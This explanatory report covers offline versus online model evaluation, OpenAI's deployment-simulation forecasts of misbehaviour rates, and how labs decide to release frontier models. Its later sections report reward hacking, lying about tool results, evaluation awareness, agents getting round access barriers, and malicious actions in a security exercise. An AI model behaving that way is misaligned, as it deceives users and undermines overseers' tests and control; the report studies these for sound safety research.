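*150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019), which covers about 150 models at Booking.com, reports that raising a model's offline score often did not increase its business value, even though machine learning projects tended to bring larger gains than other successful projects. Across 23 comparisons of a new model with an earlier successful one, the correlation between the offline change and the business change was −0.1, according to Data Science Central's *Surprise*.

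The paper suggests several explanations. The existing model may already deliver most of the available value, or the new one may treat too few users differently. Very accurate predictions can unsettle people. A model can also improve on a measure that no longer tracks the real goal. For example, one model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on screen. Users clicked to compare them, but the choice overwhelmed them and they booked less.

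However, the figure of −0.1 is weak evidence that offline scores are useless. With 23 comparisons, the 90% range runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, which includes a modest positive link. Teams also rarely run A/B tests on candidates that did badly offline, so a record of past tests may omit the cases where the offline score was most informative.

Noise can hide a real link as well. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, shows that

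observed R² = true R² × (offline reliability) × (online reliability),

where R² is the squared correlation and reliability is the share of the variation in measured changes that comes from real differences. In Schultzberg's example the true R² is 0.6, but reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 reduce the observed figure to 0.24.

Offline tests did much better at Amazon. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models*, compared 114 pairs of search models using interleaving. The best offline measures, which gave more credit for placing purchased products near the top, gave the higher score to the model that sold more units in 94% of all pairs and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a significant online difference.

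The choice of offline measure strongly affected the result. Agreement over all pairs fell to between 71% and 75% when Wang and colleagues at Amazon scored the top ten results by each product's estimated probability of purchase instead of by actual purchases. Amazon probably succeeded partly because it measured purchases both offline and online, and because it used interleaving, which is less noisy than an A/B test. Booking.com's test was also harder to pass because it looked for a relationship between the sizes of the changes, while Amazon needed only their direction to match.

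Agreement rates can be misleading if one side usually wins. Some companies sell language models that predict which of two web pages will win an A/B test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) warns that published collections of such tests consist mostly of wins for the changed page, so a model biased toward the changed page can look 75–85% accurate. Offline results can also depend on how researchers prepare the data. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) found that measured differences between recommendation models may come as much from the test procedure as from the models.

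For products built on language models, Schultzberg proposes a rule for when to skip the A/B test. A company uses its past changes to estimate how well offline gains predict online ones. It then releases a change that has at least a 90% chance of helping online, drops one that has at most a 10% chance, and runs an A/B test on the rest. In a hypothetical support agent whose offline gains predict online ones fairly well, an offline gain of 2.94 points is enough to release a change and a loss of 3.02 points is enough to drop it, but 80% of changes still need an A/B test.

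The rule was of no use on real data. Schultzberg took 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy and had a language model rate how clearly each headline described its article. Differences in the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. The rule required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change still needed an A/B test. Clear headlines may not attract clicks, so this result is a poor guide to how a rating more closely related to clicks would perform.

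A company that starts skipping A/B tests stops collecting the data it needs to check the rule. Schultzberg recommends still running A/B tests on some changes, chosen at random.

### Learning from a deliberately worse model

Teams can use the worsened-model test in Breck and colleagues' checklist to measure how an offline score relates to real results. Suppose the travel site shuffles some of its search results so that the offline score falls by five points, and bookings fall by 2%. The team then knows that the score reflects something guests care about, and can guess that one point corresponds to about 0.4% of bookings. If bookings hardly change in a large enough test, the team should look for a better offline measure.

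Making a model much worse is easier than making it much better, and large effects take far fewer users to detect. An effect five times as large takes about a twenty-fifth as many. But gains may level off as the model improves beyond its current quality, as Booking.com's experience suggests, so a loss from a worse model doesn't guarantee a similar gain from a better one. Shuffling results to make a model worse may also harm users differently from the errors that the next model would correct.

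Running older models on live traffic shows how quickly a model goes stale. If last month's model does as well as this week's, weekly retraining may not be worth the effort.

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) describe a live test at OTTO, a German online shop. They trained one recommendation model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, they gave five groups of users different settings of this balance and recorded 26.5 million displayed recommendations.

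Wilm and Normann measured offline recall as the share of clicked products that the model had placed in its top 20. When recall rose 1%, the click rate rose 0.9%, but the share of clicks that led to an order fell 0.2%. A team that looked only at orders per click would have thought higher recall was harmful, although the settings with higher recall sold more units overall. For models with only one goal, Wilm and Normann suggest making the model worse by a controlled amount, using a training penalty that pushes it towards treating all products alike.

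### When small trials mislead

A small trial can miss a rare harm. If the fraud company's canary handles 100,000 payments without a particular serious error, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At full traffic, that rate could still produce 30 errors a week. Searching stored cases for the conditions that cause the error is usually more practical than extending the canary until the error occurs.

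Other effects appear only after the test ends. Users may try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, or they may need weeks to discover what has improved. OpenAI had to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though it had done well in an A/B test.

People also change what they ask of a language model once they have seen its answers. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example in which 100 users of each model start by requesting a routine email. Those who get an unusable draft stop. Those who get an ordinary one make another routine request, and those who get an excellent one try something difficult. The new model writes far more excellent drafts:

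| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts for routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts for difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 10 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Usable drafts in the second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model is at least as good at each kind of request, but the old one would score higher in an A/B test because its users make easier requests. A model could also score higher by steering people towards easier requests. Li recommends reporting what users asked for and how the model did on each type of task, along with the total.

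Discarding the first days of a test to remove the effect of novelty doesn't solve this problem, because it gives more weight to later requests, and by then the two groups may be asking for very different things. A short test can also miss an improvement if users have learned from the old model not to attempt difficult tasks.

A/B tests usually assume that one user's treatment doesn't affect another's results, which is often false when users compete for something. If the travel site's candidate helps its users find the best rooms sooner, fewer good rooms remain for the incumbent's users. The measured gain in bookings then includes some that the incumbent's users would otherwise have made, so part of it will disappear when everyone has the new model.

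The fraud company has a similar problem with thieves. A thief whose payment the candidate stops may try again with another card, and in a 5% canary that card will probably go to the incumbent. Fraud then falls in the candidate's group and rises in the incumbent's, although the total may not change. The company could reduce this effect by using one model for all of a shop's customers, but it would then have far fewer independent groups to compare and would need a longer test.

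## Can developers predict how often a language model will misbehave after release?

The fraud company learned from its canary only that serious errors were rarer than about 3 in 100,000, and it had to test the model on real customers to learn that. The developer of a popular chatbot would like to know such rates before anyone uses the new model, since a fault in one out of 50,000 replies can reach many people every day. Most safety tests can't measure these rates because testers choose cases that are difficult.

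How often a model misbehaves depends both on how often each situation comes up and on what the model does in it:

overall rate = sum over all situations of (share of conversations in that situation) × (chance of misbehaviour there).

Suppose impostors contact the card company's support agent in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, and the agent believes 20% of them. An impostor then succeeds in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A test made up entirely of impostors would measure how often the agent believes them, but not how often they contact it.

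OpenAI has long used a test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations in which its earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the test's results with the rates of misbehavior in actual use of ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the test's prompts about hate, but produced hateful content in only 38 of every 100,000 real replies, a rate about 400 times lower. A developer can't predict the real rate by dividing the test result by 400, because the two rates can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

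### How the simulation works

OpenAI's alternative, Deployment Simulation, keeps situations in roughly the proportions in which users create them. It has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the incumbent. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The candidate writes the next reply, in a copy of the product that is as realistic as the team can make it.
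3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team isn't yet tracking.
4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list and settles on a grader for each, which here is a language model with a fixed prompt. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on the candidate's real replies and compares the two rates.

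Among older methods, Deployment Simulation is most similar to a shadow test, but it replays stored conversations instead of using live requests, and it produces a forecast that can turn out to be wrong.

The team forecasts how often its graders will flag a reply, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves. If a grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast may match the measured rate even though the model lies twice as often.

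### Did it predict which problems would grow?

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates don't cover all ChatGPT use.

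The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as praise for extremists, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April 2026, about a month and a half after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't influence the forecasts.

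Nine kinds of forbidden content also had a Challenging Prompts score, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

This is a good result for the simulation, but it is less decisive than it looks. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts, though the simulation got all four right. Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the test could not have predicted a change in either direction. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. Their predictions differed in only eight comparisons, and the simulation was right in six of those. Developers also can't know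 before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so they can't tell which predictions to trust more.

### Did it predict the rates themselves?

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast by dividing the larger of the two rates, forecast and actual, by the smaller. By this measure, the median error was 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a behaviour really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were about ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

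| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating "facts" its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
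| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful, since it predicted that the behaviour would triple. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times too low. From that forecast, OpenAI would have expected a known problem to nearly vanish, but it became three times as common.

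Forecasts have to beat a very cheap alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues used a score that measures how surprising the outcome is under each forecast. If a grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption. The test gave no support to the hypothesis that simulation is more accurate overall (p = 0.66).

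Common behaviours affect this average far more than rare ones, so the result depends on a few rows of the table. Most of the simulation's advantage came from its results for lying about tools, but its results for false facts and calculator hacking cancelled that advantage. With only false facts excluded, the simulation would have done better overall. One release and 20 behaviours are too few to settle the question.

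The forecasts beat the no-change assumption more often when a behaviour's rate had changed substantially. By the ratio measure, they did so on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This would be expected if the simulation picks up real changes but adds some error of its own, because the no-change assumption is already close to correct when rates change little.

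Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. Any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the actual rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that rates would not change.

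The simulation had a lower average error than rates estimated from the hard prompts. For each type of content, the researchers made those estimates by fitting a line to data from the three earlier models, relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real rate. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent crime, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

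The simulation did better on six of the nine types of content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The same comparison gave p = 0.13 with the forecasts they had filed before the release.

### Changed conversations or an unrealistic copy

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulated product doesn't behave like the real one. Once the new model is in use, a team can separate these causes by running the simulation again on the new model's own conversations. For GPT-5.4,

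forecast / actual rate = (simulation on old conversations / simulation on new conversations) × (simulation on new conversations / actual rate).

In the first ratio on the right, only the conversations differ, so it measures how much they have shifted. The second compares the same model on the same kind of conversations inside and outside the simulation, so it measures how realistic the simulation is. If a behaviour had a rate of 10 in the old simulation, 20 in the new one and 16 in real use, the shift in conversations would have made the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the simulation's inaccuracy would have made it too high by a factor of 1.25. These errors would partly cancel, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.6.

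For GPT-5.4, the unrealistic copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault, which they have since corrected, was generating the replies through different software from the live product's. If so, this problem is easier to solve than predicting what users will ask next.

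The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, so not all of the weekly variation came from users. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that using the most recent ones would have been better.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives some evidence of improvement. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was only 1.2-fold. This test measures how realistic the simulation is, but it leaves out errors caused by a shift in conversations. The most important test is to check OpenAI's earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to do this fairly.

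For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, OpenAI simulated the old and new models on the same conversations and compared the results, which cancels out any bias that affects both models equally. OpenAI forecast about the same amount of forbidden content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and harmful replies about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It counted a change as real if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, but did not correct for testing several categories, so one of these changes could easily be noise.

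### Finding problems nobody was tracking

A team can forecast a rate only for behaviour it has thought to measure. The audit in step 3 is meant to find other behaviours, and calculator hacking is the only case that tests whether it does. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that is rewarded in training but isn't what its developers wanted. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before the real release, even though the older model's replies in the conversations used for the simulation contained no calculator hacking.

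Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the audit would find something rarer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited the real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that any kind they missed occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies, because a behaviour this common should appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies and would almost certainly appear at least ten times. But this assumes that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears ten times, and detecting calculator hacking isn't enough to establish that.

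### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They first gave a separate copy of the model complete records of conversations and tasks, and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test. Many of the tests were recognisable from exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it mistook for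 tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on two groups of alignment tests. They also looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs on those tests. On all three measures, the simulation's rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

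In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue from another model's replies, which might be unlike its own. The comparison also covers only ChatGPT conversations, and simulating an agent's work is harder.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests. The team can't let an unreleased candidate use the real tools, because it might delete data or leak secrets. The team often can't rebuild the exact files and services from the original task either.

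Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the simulated responses realistic, they gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, where it could run commands, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. If the candidate model made the same call as the original agent, the simulator could return the same result.

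The researchers then showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated ending to each task and asked which was real. When the tool simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all the aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to chance. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a stronger or different judge might still tell the endings apart.

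OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a full use of the method, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

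This halving is harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. Another difficulty is that Astra's simulated endings were judged real only 42.6% of the time. But when OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

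The other difficulty is that the monitor relies on the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found in other tests that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in that reasoning. The monitor may therefore miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, just as the support agent's grader could favour a more persuasive candidate.

OpenAI's stress tests produce much higher figures. In one, each run began just after the agent met a barrier, such as a message denying it access. Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these cases were minor, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the serious flags, but the main difference is that every run starts at a barrier. Developers need such a test to learn what an agent does when blocked, and the simulation to learn how often its misbehaviour will trouble users.

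### Trying it with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting the collectors publish their chats. The researchers had newer models rewrite the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat predictions correctly identified which would misbehave more, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

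Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give a fuller account, covering five OpenAI models, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations predate the behaviour. But 95% of the forecasts could be placed only within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they rarely test the long tasks where such behaviour arises.

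Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on dishonesty and similar behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error increased much more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know whether the model was actually uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers by how often a GPT-5.4 judge found anything wrong with their responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The same general tendency may underlie both ordinary faults and serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. The ranking is less persuasive than the rest of their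 work because they couldn't check it against how often the models misbehave in use, since OpenAI has no such record for its competitors' models.

### What replayed conversations leave out

In OpenAI's experiments, the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and a team would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimate to account for this. If such conversations make up 1% of real use but half of the sample, each failure found among them would count as one fiftieth of a failure. This requires the team to know which conversations are risky.

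Some situations may never appear in the old conversations. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated cybersecurity exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took a range of malicious actions, including attempts to slip harmful code into other people's software. Staff asking a coding agent to fix a bug would rarely create that situation, so replaying their requests would be a poor way to find the behaviour.

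Old conversations also reflect what people asked the old model to do. When a new model can do more, users bring it harder requests. Li gives the example of people who moved on from routine emails after getting an excellent first draft. For GPT-5.4, changes in the conversations reduced the forecasts' accuracy fairly little, but each release in the study was a modest update to the same chatbot. A new tool or a large jump in ability could change the requests much more.

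The simulation also stops after one reply, or after one turn of an agent's work, so it can't show how the user responds. In Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), language models searched real conversations for signs that the user was becoming unhappy. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. One user asked for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and discovered only after running it that it deleted entire rows. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help, which would look harmless in a single reply.

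Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns of conversation, but those experiments were preliminary. Simulating several turns also requires writing the user's replies, and a language model playing the user may not get upset or lose patience when a real person would.

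## How do AI labs decide that a frontier model is safe to release?

A lab can replay old conversations to forecast how often a new model will mislead its users, but this doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. For frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, labs decide separately whether such dangers should prevent release. The fraud company's gate blocks a candidate that is worse than the incumbent, whereas a danger threshold can block one for being better at something harmful, such as finding security flaws in other people's software, even if it has passed every quality test.

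A lab may still release a model that crosses a threshold if it judges the safeguards strong enough. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller models that detect and block dangerous requests and replies), or restrict the model to customers it has vetted. The lab therefore has to estimate both what the model could do without safeguards and how hard they would be to bypass.

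### The thresholds and who applies them

Each lab writes its own thresholds. These are the main ones for misuse:

| Threshold | What it means |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm |
| OpenAI: Critical | The model could open up new, unprecedented routes to severe harm |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon |
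| Anthropic: CB-2 | The model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
| Google: critical capability level | Without further safeguards, the model may pose a severe risk |

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

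Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an internal body must approve a safety case before a broad release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that follows companies' policies. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google adopted the current version of the framework in April, when it also added "tracked" capability levels in some areas, according to an update to an earlier post by Google DeepMind (2025).

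Anthropic has moved furthest from a simple pass-or-fail test. In February, it rewrote its voluntary policy (Anthropic, 2026) to put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, part of an online guide to one of the company's safety reports. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and must discuss how any significantly more capable model changes the analysis in the last report. An overall assessment can include evidence that a threshold leaves out, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company has broken its own rule.

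At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people inside the company make the decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy gave the final word to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the framework's tracked levels but finds its new section on governance thin and its external accountability limited. The labs choose their own pass criteria, whereas a manufacturer that wants to update a medical device under an advance plan needs the FDA to accept its criteria first.

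METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that only eight included conditions for halting development.

### Testing for an ability nobody may use

A lab can't test for CB-2 by having someone build a new weapon, so it sets harmless problems that need similar skills. To test Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

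In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, and in the other, 14 of 16 did. Graders estimated that work done in 16 hours with the model would take 15 eight-hour days, or 120 hours, to reproduce without it. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. But no plan made with Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

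Mowshowitz agreed with that conclusion but wanted to know what result would have led to the opposite one. The fraud company wrote down its limits before it saw any scores. If Anthropic had no such limit, a result of 20 days instead of 15 might have led to the same conclusion.

The exercise is also small. If 16 independent attempts at a task all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). The participants worked in teams, so there were fewer than 16 independent attempts. An exercise this small can show that a model doesn't reliably make up for missing experts, but it can't rule out occasional success, which would be enough for a determined group that can try many times.

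Mowshowitz also had a broader doubt. He expected the modest improvements from one model to the next to give way at some point to a sudden jump, perhaps because somebody finds a way around the failings that now hold the models back. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," Mowshowitz wrote. The arithmetic of long projects supports this worry. If a model gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time, it completes the whole project 11% of the time, but at 95% per step it completes it 60% of the time. A test that scores single steps would show steady progress while the chance of completing a dangerous project rose more than fivefold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model acts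 against its developers' intentions.

Testers can also run out of hard problems. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It couldn't find one, and the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the general trend in capabilities, a little extra information from Anthropic, and the poor choices it saw the model make in open-ended research.

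When tests are inconclusive, a lab has to decide whether to err on the side of caution. OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. Its framework counts a model as Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Treating such a result as a warning helps protect against a weak test missing a dangerous model, but as models outgrow the available tests, labs will get this result more often, including for models that aren't dangerous.

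Labs can also change a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for new weapons and the automation of AI research. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Days later Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its research threshold. Mowshowitz, who had accepted the biology decision, rejected this one. A lab may have good reasons to revise a vague definition, but outsiders should still check a new model against both the old wording and the new, for the same reason that the fraud company would not let its modelling team redefine recall just before a release.

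### Claude Mythos, from restricted to public

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. The main worry was hacking. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* (2026) argued that a public release would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

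Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence. Its report, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not determine how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws. Even so, the delay cost Anthropic only some sales, while a mistaken release could have done damage that rolling back the model would not undo.

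Anthropic seems to have decided not to release Mythos Preview for reasons outside its formal thresholds. Its system card for Mythos 5.2 covers hacking in a separate chapter from the tests that the company's scaling policy requires. Anthropic might have released Mythos Preview if it had considered only those thresholds.

Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for partners who already had Mythos Preview. They are the same model with different levels of safeguards. In Fable, classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or frontier model development and route them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public release relied on those classifiers because the underlying model was at least as good at hacking as the one Anthropic had withheld.

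In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing code to exploit a software flaw, but only modestly above Mythos Preview. It was therefore a small improvement for the partners who already had Mythos Preview. Without safeguards, it would have been a very large improvement for the public, who had never had Mythos Preview. A lab that compared a new model only with a predecessor the public never had would underestimate how much a public release changes.

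On biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. CB-2 requires a model to do the work of rare experts, not just help them, so a model can be considerably more dangerous than its predecessor and still remain under the threshold.

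A model that behaves better in tests can do more harm in use. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8% of tests, compared with 25% for a model two generations older, according to *Overview*, from the same online guide. But Anthropic thought it posed a greater risk from misalignment than any earlier model. Because it behaved well, staff had used it more widely, often giving it more power and checking on it less. Suppose a new model makes destructive mistakes about 31 times less often, the ratio of those two figures. If it takes ten times as many actions and each mistake does five times as much damage, total harm still rises by 60%. A quality gate that compares only error rates would count the new model as an improvement.

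Anthropic later raised its assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low" with Mythos 5.1, which was released by September. It kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

In November, Anthropic again released one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The finding that the model was below CB-2 matters most for Mythos, whose biology safeguards are looser. If a dishonest employee at a verified laboratory, or a thief who had stolen its password, tried to misuse Mythos, only the limits of the model's ability would stop them.

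### Gemini 4 Argon and the problem of hidden reasoning

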